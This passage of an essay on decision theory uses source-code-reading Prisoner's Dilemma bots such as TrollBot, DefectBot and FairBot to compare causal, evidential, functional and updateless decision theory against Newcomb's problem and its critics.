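Not everyone accepts that the puzzles are the same. Badici (2023) calls Lewis's claim "the one-problem thesis" and reports an objection that Lewis overlooks differences in what the players know. Howard Sobel granted that many cases fit both descriptions but doubted that all Prisoner's Dilemmas do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who think the puzzles differ significantly. Two strangers in separate cells may have little reason to expect to choose alike. Lewis accepts that every theory recommends defection in such a case, though he would still call it a version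 of Newcomb's problem.

Programs that read source code avoid much of this difficulty, because one program can have very good grounds for predicting what another will do. Barasz and colleagues call their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma "analogous to Newcomb's problem", and the analogy is unusually close with TrollBot. They also say that proposals for solving Newcomb's problem inspired their work.

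### One DefectBot and one TrollBot

Suppose a player meets one DefectBot and one TrollBot. It defects against TrollBot in any case, since TrollBot doesn't respond to how the player treats it. The only open question is what to do against DefectBot. With the usual payoffs, the player gets 0 from DefectBot by cooperating and 1 by defecting. It gets 3 from TrollBot if TrollBot cooperates and 1 if TrollBot defects. The totals for both matches are:

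| | TrollBot cooperates | TrollBot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates with DefectBot | 3 | 1 |
| Player defects against DefectBot | 4 | 2 |

Defecting against DefectBot is better by 1 point in each column. But TrollBot cooperates only with players that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Players that do so end with 3 points, and players that defect end with 2.

The parts correspond as follows.

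| Newcomb's problem | One DefectBot and one TrollBot |
|---|---|
| Taking only the opaque box | Cooperating with DefectBot |
| Taking both boxes | Defecting against DefectBot |
| The $1,000 | The extra point from defecting against DefectBot |
| The million | The 2 extra points if TrollBot cooperates |
| The being's prediction | TrollBot's search for a proof |

The player always gets at least 1 point from TrollBot. If we subtract that point from every total, the top row becomes 2 and 0 and the bottom row becomes 3 and 1, which are the payoffs of a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The player's choice therefore has the same payoffs as a match against the near-copy in Lewis's argument, although neither actual opponent resembles the player.

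CDT and EDT disagree here as they do about Newcomb's boxes. Suppose the player is already running and TrollBot has a copy of its code. If p is the probability that TrollBot cooperates, CDT values cooperation with DefectBot at 1 + 2p and defection at 2 + 2p, so it recommends defection whatever p is. EDT values cooperation at 3 points and defection at 2, so it recommends cooperation. They disagree only because the code is already fixed. An author who is still writing the program can cause TrollBot to cooperate by writing one that provably cooperates with DefectBot, which is consistent with CDT.

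The dominance argument also depends on how we label the columns. If we labelled them "TrollBot predicts correctly" and "TrollBot predicts incorrectly", cooperating with DefectBot would bring 3 or 1 and defecting would bring 2 or 4, so neither choice would dominate. Nozick discusses the same relabelling for the boxes. A causal theorist will say that the original columns are the right ones, because the player can't influence what TrollBot does but partly determines whether its prediction is correct.

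A defender of CDT can also object to comparing the cooperators' 3 points with the defectors' 2. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American*, complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice. By the same reasoning, cooperators score more because TrollBot treats them better, and each of them would have scored 4 by defecting with TrollBot's move unchanged. The objection is serious, but defectors still score only 2 points.

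### When TrollBot can be wrong

TrollBot relies on proof, but we can replace it with a bot that relies on a fallible prediction. This bot cooperates if it predicts that the player will cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. Let q be the probability that its prediction is correct, whichever choice the player makes.

A player that cooperates with DefectBot gets S from that match. It gets T from TrollBot with probability q and P with probability 1 − q, so its expected total is

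S + qT + (1 − q)P.

A player that defects against DefectBot gets P from that match. TrollBot now cooperates only if it has made a mistake, so the expected total is

P + (1 − q)T + qP.

Subtracting the second total from the first shows that EDT recommends cooperating with DefectBot when

(2q − 1)(T − P) > P − S.

The right-hand side is what the player loses by cooperating with DefectBot. On the left, T − P is what the player gains if TrollBot cooperates, and 2q − 1 is how much more likely TrollBot is to cooperate if the player cooperates with DefectBot. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 2(2q − 1) > 1, so q must exceed 0.75. At exactly 0.75, both choices average 2.5 points. At 0.9, cooperating averages 2.8 and defecting 2.2. If TrollBot guesses at random, q is 0.5, and cooperating averages 2 points while defecting averages 3.

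In the usual Newcomb problem, the same calculation gives (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000, so q need only exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis gives a general formula for the threshold, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. For the boxes, r is 1/1,000, and for DefectBot and TrollBot it is 1/2. TrollBot has to be much more reliable than Newcomb's predictor because the reward it offers is only twice what the player gives up.

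Adding TrollBots lowers the threshold. If all of them have the same reliability, the threshold for q is 0.625 with two TrollBots and one DefectBot, and 0.525 with ten TrollBots. With 500 TrollBots, the possible gain is 1,000 points for a sacrifice of 1, the same ratio as in Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is again 0.5005.

CDT and EDT disagree only when the prediction is accurate enough for the reward on offer. Below that threshold, for example when q is 0.7, both recommend defecting against DefectBot.

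Lewis's formula uses the average of a predictor's reliabilities for cooperators and defectors, so it also covers predictors that recognise one kind of player better than the other. For example, a TrollBot that can search only proofs up to some length never mistakes a defector for a cooperator, but it may miss a cooperator whose proof is too long. Its reliability is 1 for defectors, so its average exceeds 0.75 if it recognises more than half of the cooperators. A player that expects TrollBot to find the proof with probability 0.6 averages 2.2 points by cooperating with DefectBot and gets exactly 2 by defecting.

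### Where the likeness is imperfect

Nozick warned against settling a hard case by pointing to an easier one with the same structure. Whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. So the matching tables don't prove that someone who takes one box must cooperate with DefectBot. The differences between the cases still need checking.

The most obvious difference is that the sacrifice and the reward come in separate matches, against different players. In Newcomb's problem, both boxes are in front of the player, who makes one choice about them. A program that meets DefectBot sees only DefectBot's code, so it must already know that the field includes a TrollBot to take the reward into account. If it considers each match separately, it will defect in both without counting the lost reward. For a player that knows the field and wants the highest total, splitting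 the sacrifice and the reward between two matches doesn't change the totals. The order of the matches doesn't matter either, by Lewis's argument that a prediction may come before, during or after the choice.

TrollBot's test also concerns a move the player may never make, whereas Newcomb's being predicts a choice the player will face. If the field has TrollBots but no DefectBots, there is in effect no small box to give up.

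Proof also changes which prediction errors are possible. The player in Newcomb's problem trusts the being because of its record, and can imagine being the rare person who takes both boxes and finds the million. If PA is sound, no program can do the equivalent against the original TrollBot and score 4, because TrollBot never cooperates with a program that defects against DefectBot. A program can score 1, but only by cooperating with DefectBot when PA can't prove that it does.

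Some people think that one-boxing is plainly rational when the prediction is certain to be right, because the choice is then between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's reply that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. This reply is harder to state for TrollBot. To say that a cooperator would have scored 4 by defecting, we have to suppose that its code returns D against DefectBot while TrollBot still has a valid proof that the same code returns C. A causal theorist can hold TrollBot's move fixed, but then has to explain what it means to suppose that a program returns something it provably doesn't.

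TrollBot also differs from the inherited disease because its move can depend on the player's reasoning. Arguing himself into playing baseball doesn't change the man's genes. TrollBot's proof is about the move that the player's code produces, so it takes into account any reasoning the code does first. A program that reasons its way to cooperating with DefectBot therefore wins TrollBot's cooperation, as long as PA can prove that the program cooperates. A player that tossed a coin would not, because PA couldn't prove that it cooperates. Newcomb's being treats players who choose at random in much the same way.

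Neither TrollBot nor the being in Newcomb's problem acts for its own gain, whereas Lewis's prisoner has money at stake. The being doesn't care who gets the million. TrollBot receives points, but its code doesn't use them, and it gets 0 from a player that exploits it. The LessWrong post *Reframing Acausal Trolling as Acausal Patronage* makes the related point that TrollBot doesn't seem to act in its own interests, and contrasts it with PrudentBot, which creates the opposite incentive. PrudentBot is like a being that fills the opaque box only for people who take both boxes. That version wouldn't be puzzling, because the choice that brings the reward is also the dominant one.

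FairBot also rewards cooperation, but only cooperation with itself. A match against it is already a Newcomb problem. Defecting earns 1 more point whichever move FairBot makes, but players that provably cooperate get 2 points and players that defect get 1. If FairBot also predicted correctly only with probability q, cooperators would average 2q points and defectors 3 − 2q, so cooperating would again score higher when q is above 0.75.

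The two thresholds agree only because of the payoffs chosen. If S falls from 0 to −10, cooperating with a fallible FairBot is still better than defecting when q is above 13/14, or about 0.93, because a player that cooperates with a reliable FairBot seldom receives S. But a player that cooperates with DefectBot always receives S, and so now scores 11 points less in that match than it would by defecting. A single TrollBot can add at most 2 points, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't make cooperating with DefectBot worthwhile.

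## Whether the case supports choosing by policy

TrollBot seems to show that a rational player should choose a whole policy, or at least should look beyond the effects of each act. The argument has four premises:

1. Some opponents respond to a player's whole policy. TrollBot's move depends on what the player does against DefectBot.
2. A player that judges each act by its effects defects against DefectBot, because this gains a point and changes nothing else.
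3. If there are enough TrollBots, a player whose policy includes provable cooperation with DefectBot earns more.
4. A theory of rational choice should recommend whatever earns more.

The premise about opponents is true because of how TrollBot is coded, and we can calculate which policy earns more. A player that judges acts by their effects may defect or cooperate, depending on when it chooses and what it has seen. Philosophers mostly dispute the last premise.

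One DefectBot and one TrollBot are enough to test the argument. As before, a player that defects against TrollBot scores 3 points in total if it provably cooperates with DefectBot, and 2 if it defects against DefectBot too.

### Choosing a program before play

An author who picks a program before TrollBot reads it can cause TrollBot to cooperate, so CDT and EDT both recommend submitting a program that provably cooperates with DefectBot. The author chooses by policy only because the act is choosing a program, and the case gives no reason to give up CDT.

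But CDT recommends that the author submit a program that won't follow CDT during play. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this against CDT because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. They add that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would drop CDT for future problems but keep it for any already under way. Such a program would start cooperating with DefectBot to get TrollBots that haven't yet read its code to cooperate, but it wouldn't do so for TrollBots that have already read it. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and think rationality can be inconsistent over time.

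### Choosing after TrollBot has moved

Now suppose TrollBot has read the code and fixed its move, and the player must decide without seeing that move. This version matches Newcomb's problem, so CDT recommends defecting against DefectBot and EDT recommends cooperating.

Comparing whole policies wouldn't change CDT's answer, because defecting in both matches is still best if TrollBot's move stays the same under every policy. To recommend cooperation, a theory needs a different account of what follows from a choice.

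Functional decision theory (FDT) offers one. It is the view that you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If we imagine that the sum is different and that one calculator therefore gives a different answer, we should imagine the other giving that answer too.

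Each theory scores an act a, after an observation x, by the expected value E of the outcome V:

- EDT: E(V | act = a, observation = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(output of the procedure on x = a))

The bar means "given". The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable and changes only what depends on it. CDT applies it to the physical act, so TrollBot's earlier move stays as it was. FDT applies it to the output of the player's procedure, and TrollBot's move depends on that output. An FDT player therefore reasons as follows:

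1. TrollBot's move depends on what my procedure returns when I meet DefectBot.
2. If it returns C, I get 0 from DefectBot. TrollBot has found its proof and cooperates, so I get 3 from TrollBot. The total is 3.
3. If it returns D, I get 1 from DefectBot. TrollBot has no proof and defects, so I get 1 from TrollBot. The total is 2.
4. The first total is higher, so my procedure returns C.

EDT, which evaluates each act by what it is evidence of, gives the same totals. EDT and FDT differ when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the player's reasoning. In Nozick's example of the inherited disease, FDT permits the man to become an academic, because whether he inherited the disease doesn't depend on how he reasons.

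Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a homeowner who may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that the house is fine, so EDT recommends paying. But paying can't remove termites, and both CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Someone who wants to cooperate with DefectBot because of TrollBot, but doesn't want to pay just to get evidence that the house is fine, therefore has a reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

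Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. One of UDT's main ideas is that an agent should consider what follows from its algorithm's output, including effects on other systems that run the same algorithm. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) credits this idea to Wei Dai and Yudkowsky, who reached it independently.

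A UDT player compares the four policies for the two matches. Cooperating with both opponents earns 2 points, and so does defecting against both. Cooperating only with TrollBot earns 1. Cooperating only with DefectBot earns 3, so UDT recommends that policy.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each act, it looks for a proof in PA that the act would bring that outcome, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. Against an identical opponent, it finds no proof that either act brings 3 points. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates.

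The same method can handle DefectBot and TrollBot if both the player and TrollBot limit the length of the proofs they search, and TrollBot's limit is much larger. The player finds no proof that either act brings 4 points, then looks for a proof that cooperating with DefectBot brings 3. If the player's code returns C, a record of the run proves that it does, and TrollBot can search far enough to find that proof. The player can prove this in a few steps, so it cooperates.

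If neither program's proof search has a limit, TrollBot defects. The player considers 3 points only after failing to find a proof about 4, and PA can't prove that an unlimited search for a PA proof fails. PA therefore can't prove what the player ends up doing, so TrollBot never finds the proof it needs. Soares and Fallenstein warn that UDT has this weakness when other agents search for proofs about what it will do. A program hard-coded to cooperate with DefectBot would have won TrollBot's cooperation without any reasoning.

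### Choosing after seeing TrollBot cooperate

EDT also recommends defection if the player learns TrollBot's move first. Suppose TrollBot cooperates if it can prove that the player would cooperate with DefectBot after seeing TrollBot cooperate. The player meets TrollBot first, defects, sees that TrollBot cooperated, and collects 3 points, which leaves only the match with DefectBot.

CDT recommends defecting for the extra point. EDT does too, because cooperating with DefectBot gives the player no new evidence about a move it has already seen. Under both theories, the player totals 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

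FDT still recommends cooperating. The player considers what its decision procedure returns when it sees that TrollBot has cooperated. If the procedure returns C, TrollBot cooperates and the player's total is 3. If it returns D, TrollBot would have defected, so the player would never have reached this situation and would have scored 1 point in each match, for a total of 2. FDT therefore chooses 3 over 2, even though the player can see that the 3 points are already secured.

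A player using UDT considers what to do after either move by TrollBot. The next table gives each policy's expected total, assuming the player always defects against TrollBot itself. The last column replaces TrollBot's proof with a prediction that is right 90% of the time.

| Policy towards DefectBot | TrollBot always right | TrollBot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.8 |
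| Cooperate only if TrollBot cooperated | 3 | 2.9 |
| Cooperate only if TrollBot defected | 1 | 1.3 |
| Never cooperate | 2 | 2.2 |

If TrollBot is right with probability q, cooperating with DefectBot only after seeing TrollBot cooperate averages 2 + q points, and never cooperating averages 4 − 2q. The first policy is therefore best when q is above 2/3. When the player couldn't see TrollBot's move, q had to be above 3/4. The threshold is lower here because a player that sees TrollBot wrongly defect can defect against DefectBot and get a point.

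Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure, which they credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if she predicts that the player would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. They argue that this is equivalent to Derek Parfit's problem about a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If the driver can tell he would keep it, she leaves him in the desert. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but the player should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think such intuitions depend too much on how the story is told to be trusted.

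FDT and UDT agree about TrollBot, so the case doesn't show that a player must choose its whole policy at once. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets the procedure's output for one situation at a time. They prefer a version that chooses policies, though which version is used makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

The original TrollBot gives no reason to choose by policy, but a stricter version would. A player might face two defectors with different code and two TrollBots that each cooperate only with players that provably cooperate with both defectors. Defecting in all four matches earns 4 points, cooperating with only one defector earns 3, and cooperating with both earns 6. If an FDT player chooses its moves against the two defectors separately and expects to defect against one, it does better to defect against the other too, so its expectation can be self-fulfilling. UDT compares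 the three totals directly and recommends cooperating with both.

### LaVictoire's copying program

In 2012 LaVictoire wrote a series of forum posts about putting this kind of reasoning into a program. He was trying to formalise timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles FDT.

LaVictoire's first attempt is a program that calculates how the opponent would respond to each program that always makes the same move, then copies the one that would score highest. In Newcomb's problem, a program that always takes one box would do better than one that always takes two, so LaVictoire's program takes one. It analyzes only other, simpler programs, so it never has to calculate what would happen if its own code returned something different.

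One of this version's two faults is that a predictor might understand the simple programs but not the more complicated one that copies them, and so leave the box empty. To guard against this, LaVictoire had the program copy a simple strategy only if it can deduce that doing so will earn it at least as much as the simple strategy would.

The other fault is that two copies of the program defect against each other. Each would defect against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so neither would gain by copying CooperateBot. LaVictoire's final version also considers strategies that respond to the opponent's predicted move. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four strategies in all, including the two that ignore the prediction. One of the four makes the same move that it predicts the opponent will make. Two copies of the final program select this strategy, and an argument from Löb's theorem like the one for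 two FairBots is meant to show that both pass the check.

LaVictoire later added a warning at the top of the post that its main result is flawed as written. He first thought the flaw was fatal, but then found a fix and said he would try to repair the post. The warning doesn't identify the faulty step. A footnote does mention that a program can't always determine whether a proof doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet, so it may fail the check even when the proof exists.

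Even a repaired version would earn only 2 points in total from DefectBot and TrollBot, because it treats each match as a separate game. Against DefectBot, the best simple strategy is to defect. Against TrollBot, the best is to cooperate with predicted defectors and defect against predicted cooperators. That strategy provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, and it earns 3 points by defecting against TrollBot. But LaVictoire's program defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot won't treat it the same way. The program therefore fails its own check and defects. To earn 3 points in total, it would have to treat both matches as one game and compare strategies for the pair.

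### Committing in advance

A defender of CDT might reply that a player can get TrollBot's cooperation by committing itself in advance, without a new theory of choice. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz uses "binding", a term from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, for a commitment that turns one's future self into an automaton. Schwarz thinks that someone who expects Newcomb's problem and can bind themselves to take one box should clearly do so. They will then take one box without deciding to at that point, because they decided earlier.

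A CDT player that learns about TrollBot in time can bind itself in the same way. It will then cooperate with DefectBot even after seeing TrollBot cooperate. It scores the same as an FDT player, and the two theories differ only on whether the final move is rational.

Their scores differ if TrollBot reads the player's code before the player has heard of TrollBot. Yudkowsky and Soares object that commitments need foresight and can be costly, whereas an FDT agent acts as it would have committed itself to, without having to make the commitment. A CDT player could try to bind itself in advance for problems it hasn't yet heard of, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends.

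Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge case, but people who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. We can't say which disposition pays more without knowing which demon is more likely.

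PrudentBots create a similar problem, because they won't cooperate with a player that binds itself to cooperate with DefectBot. UDT recommends the policy with the best expected total, but the player still has to judge how many TrollBots and PrudentBots to expect. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while demons who punish them are rare. That may be true of people, but someone writing a program can't infer from it how many TrollBots there are.

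Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. If a prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, CDT tells her to stay silent. In the DefectBot match, cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 point and raises DefectBot's by 2. A CDT player that values an opponent's point more than half as much as its own therefore cooperates, even after seeing TrollBot's move.

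If it cares about TrollBot too, however, it cooperates in every match, like CooperateBot. With one TrollBot, it earns 2 points for itself over the two matches, the same as a player that always defects. It earns more than that player only with at least two TrollBots. Schwarz's approach works better for ordinary cooperation than for TrollBot, where the highest score comes from cooperating with the defector and defecting against the cooperator.

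### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Even if a disposition benefits the person who has it, the acts it leads to may be irrational. David Gauthier denied this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He described "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by defecting. If people can recognise one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers get the benefits of mutual cooperation, which people who always choose the act that benefits them most miss. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to become a constrained maximiser and to act like one.

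Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among the people who had similar ideas before them. Gauthier's constrained maximiser wouldn't cooperate with DefectBot, though, since DefectBot is sure to defect. The argument from TrollBot uses only Gauthier's inference that if a disposition is profitable, the acts it produces are rational.

Critics reject that step. Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats will have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. A causal theorist can likewise say that it may be rational to become a player that cooperates with DefectBot, but that cooperating is still a mistake once TrollBot has moved.

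MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, similarly distinguishes between evaluating acts, dispositions, rules and whole characters, since the best rule may require an act that isn't the best one available. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear which of these FDT evaluates. That cooperators earn more is a fact about players, and it supports a claim about the act only with a further premise, such as that a rational act is one the best disposition would produce.

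Yudkowsky and Soares offer support for such a premise. They say that people on all sides would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. This is some reason to doubt CDT, but Parfit's man would also be glad to have the drug, and wanting somebody to have a disposition doesn't establish that everything they do because of it is rational.

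In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz describes a case in which the best plan includes an act that isn't the best one available. A left door leads to a box with $7, and a right door leads to a room with a black box and a white box. A psychologist has predicted which box the player would take in that room, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. Suppose the player thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either box. If the prediction stays fixed, a plan to go right and take the black box is worth $5 on average, and so is a plan to go right and take the white one, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But a player who goes right will almost certainly find $10 in whichever box they take, so going right is the better act.

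A UDT player would avoid the loss by treating the prediction as dependent on the plan, which makes either plan for going right worth $10. A player who chooses plans can therefore do worse than one who chooses acts, if the first player evaluates the plans causally.

### Giving up a certain point

Under FDT and UDT, a player that has already seen TrollBot cooperate should give up a point that it could certainly have. MacAskill thinks no plausible theory can recommend this. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent that is certain of the outcome of every option to choose the best option. Here the player is certain that defecting against DefectBot brings a total of 4 and cooperating brings 3.

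MacAskill makes the objection more vivid with a case called Bomb. There are two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in Left if she predicted the player would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. The player can see the bomb in Left, next to a note saying that she predicted Right. Nobody else is alive, and no predictor will ever matter to the player again. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, even though the player will burn to death.

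FDT's defenders can justify this only by evaluating the policy. A player disposed to take Left meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while a player disposed to take Right always pays $100. Before the prediction, taking Left is the better policy unless avoiding the bomb is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that the player in the story has already seen the bomb.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a problem for MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer and bring him nothing. The principle implies that he should not pay, so anyone who thinks he should has already rejected it. A causal theorist can accept that he should not pay and explain the opposite intuition as gratitude or a regard for promises, but neither explanation applies to TrollBot.

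Schwarz argues that even the claim that FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. Among players that have seen TrollBot cooperate, those that then defect against DefectBot finish with 4 points and those that cooperate finish with 3. Across all players, if TrollBot is right 90% of the time, the best cooperative policy averages 2.9 points and never cooperating averages 2.2. Schwarz calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

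If TrollBot relies on proof in a sound system, no program can reach the total of 4. MacAskill's objection is therefore stronger when TrollBot is fallible, because some players then finish with 4.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider dispute as an impasse between firmly held intuitions, and proposes treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment. On that reading, FDT can be right about what kind of player it is best to be, even if it doesn't settle what a player should do after seeing TrollBot cooperate.

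### What "if my program did otherwise" means

FDT and UDT ask a player to compare what happens if its program returns C with what happens if it returns D. But a fixed program with a fixed input can return only one of them. If it returns C, the supposition that it returns D is logically impossible. Philosophers call this a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

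The difficulty is that a contradiction implies everything. If PA proves that a program defects against DefectBot, it also proves "if this program cooperates with DefectBot, it scores 4", and the same with 1,000 in place of 4. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can make their proof-based UDT give the wrong result when it evaluates another agent. They imagine an agent with the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, whose code always returns Low. PA proves that the agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3. If UDT considers Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the best option.

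UDT avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own options. If it found a proof that it wouldn't perform some act, it would also have a proof that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then perform that act, or another for which it found such a proof first. Performing the act would contradict the proof that it wouldn't, so if PA is sound, UDT acts only on genuine proofs. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to interpret "if my program did otherwise", and they have no method for cases that involve probabilities.

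Schwarz asks why the player must suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates here, which is at least possible. In the TrollBot case, the player would imagine that it had different code and that TrollBot had read that code.

But the answer depends on which code we imagine. TrollBot would cooperate with ListBot. It would defect against the program described earlier that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates, because PA can't prove that this program cooperates with DefectBot. ListBot and this program both cooperate with DefectBot, so "if I were a program that cooperated" doesn't settle what TrollBot would do.

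MacAskill raises a further problem about what counts as the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the foreign minus sign means "positive", both calculators run the same algorithm, and otherwise they don't. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines determines what the sign means, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary interpretation. In another case, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. This predictor doesn't run or represent the player's procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

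TrollBot avoids some of these difficulties because it reads the player's code and its own code defines what counts as cooperation. A fallible TrollBot that judged players by their authors' nationality would bring those difficulties back. EDT would still recommend cooperating with DefectBot if nationality predicted a player's move well enough, but FDT would recommend defecting because the player's procedure doesn't affect its author's nationality.

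A causal theorist can avoid supposing anything impossible by imagining that a hardware fault turns the program's C into a D after TrollBot has read the code. TrollBot's proof is still valid, and the player gets 4 points. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that a cooperator would have done better by defecting. But a program can't choose to have a hardware fault. It chooses the output of its code, which is what TrollBot's proof is about.

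## Fair tests, and why no agent is best on every field

Players that cooperate with DefectBot outscore those that don't, but only because TrollBot's author chose to reward them. Somebody could just as easily write an opponent that punishes them, as PrudentBot in effect does. A defender of CDT can therefore argue that a field of TrollBots is rigged and that a low score on it doesn't show a mistake. Whether that is right depends partly on what TrollBot responds to.

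### Acts, policies and source code

An opponent that reads a player's code can respond to how the player acts in their own match, to how the player would act in other matches, or to the text of the code. FairBot responds to the player's act in their own match, because it checks only whether the player cooperates with FairBot. TrollBot responds to how the player would act against DefectBot. CliqueBot responds to the text, so it can treat two programs differently even if they make the same move in every match.

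A decision problem is fair if agents that behave alike get the same outcome, however they arrive at their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair when it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, but not when it does so for their predicted acts. By this standard CliqueBot is unfair, and TrollBot seems fair.

The LessWrong user drnickbone uses a stricter standard in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (timeless decision theory, which LaVictoire was trying to formalise). The reward must depend only on the agent's choices in the problem at hand, not on its method of choosing or its choices in other problems. A single match against TrollBot fails this standard because TrollBot's move depends on the agent's choice in a different match, the one with DefectBot. This objection doesn't apply if the problem is the whole field, which includes the DefectBot match. So a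 fair test with TrollBots has to score the player on its total over a field that it knows about.

There is another difficulty, because TrollBot needs a proof. Consider a program that cooperates with everybody as long as PA is consistent:

```
ConsistencyBot(X): if PA is consistent then return C, else return D
```

PA is consistent, so ConsistencyBot always cooperates, as CooperateBot does. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that ConsistencyBot cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects against ConsistencyBot, which gets 0 points, and cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2, even though both programs cooperate in every match. FairBot treats them differently for the same reason.

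A TrollBot that searched for proofs in PA+1 would recognise ConsistencyBot as a cooperator, since PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent. But it would fail to recognise a program that cooperates as long as PA+1 is consistent, and every stronger system would have the same limitation with a program that relies on that system's consistency.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining likeness more narrowly. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that the two make the same move. They prove that a modal agent makes the same move against behaviourally equivalent programs. TrollBot is a modal agent, so it is fair in this sense. CliqueBot fails even this test, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a reworded one.

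The argument about DefectBot doesn't depend on TrollBot requiring a proof. Suppose TrollBot ran the player's program against DefectBot and copied the player's move. It would then treat any two programs that halt and behave alike the same way. The totals for the field with k TrollBots wouldn't change, because every program there that cooperates with DefectBot provably does so. TrollBot's unequal treatment of CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot therefore doesn't explain why cooperating with DefectBot is worthwhile.

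### No program is best against every opponent

Barasz and colleagues show in a couple of lines that no program does at least as well as every other program against every possible opponent. Take any program X, and write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 point from this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3. If X is DefectBot, a copy with an extra comment in its code gets 3.

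That opponent is unfair because it picks out X by its text. Modal agents can't do this, but even if they are the only opponents allowed, no agent does best against all of them. According to Barasz and colleagues, if two modal agents make different moves against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

TrollBot can be adapted to reward either of two agents that play differently. Suppose agent A cooperates with an opponent W and agent B defects. Replacing DefectBot with W in TrollBot's definition gives an agent that cooperates only with players it can prove cooperate with W. It never cooperates with B, because a sound proof system can't prove the false statement that B cooperates with W. It cooperates with A if its proof system is strong enough to prove that A cooperates with W. Some system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on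 is strong enough, because for any match between modal agents, one of these systems can prove the outcome. An agent that cooperates only with players that provably defect against W rewards B instead.

FairBot and PrudentBot, for example, treat CooperateBot differently. The table gives their points against two opponents that respond to this.

| Opponent cooperates if | FairBot's points | PrudentBot's points |
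|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the player cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 1 |
| PA+2 proves that the player defects against CooperateBot | 1 | 3 |

PrudentBot gets 3 in the bottom row because that opponent would also cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot exploits it.

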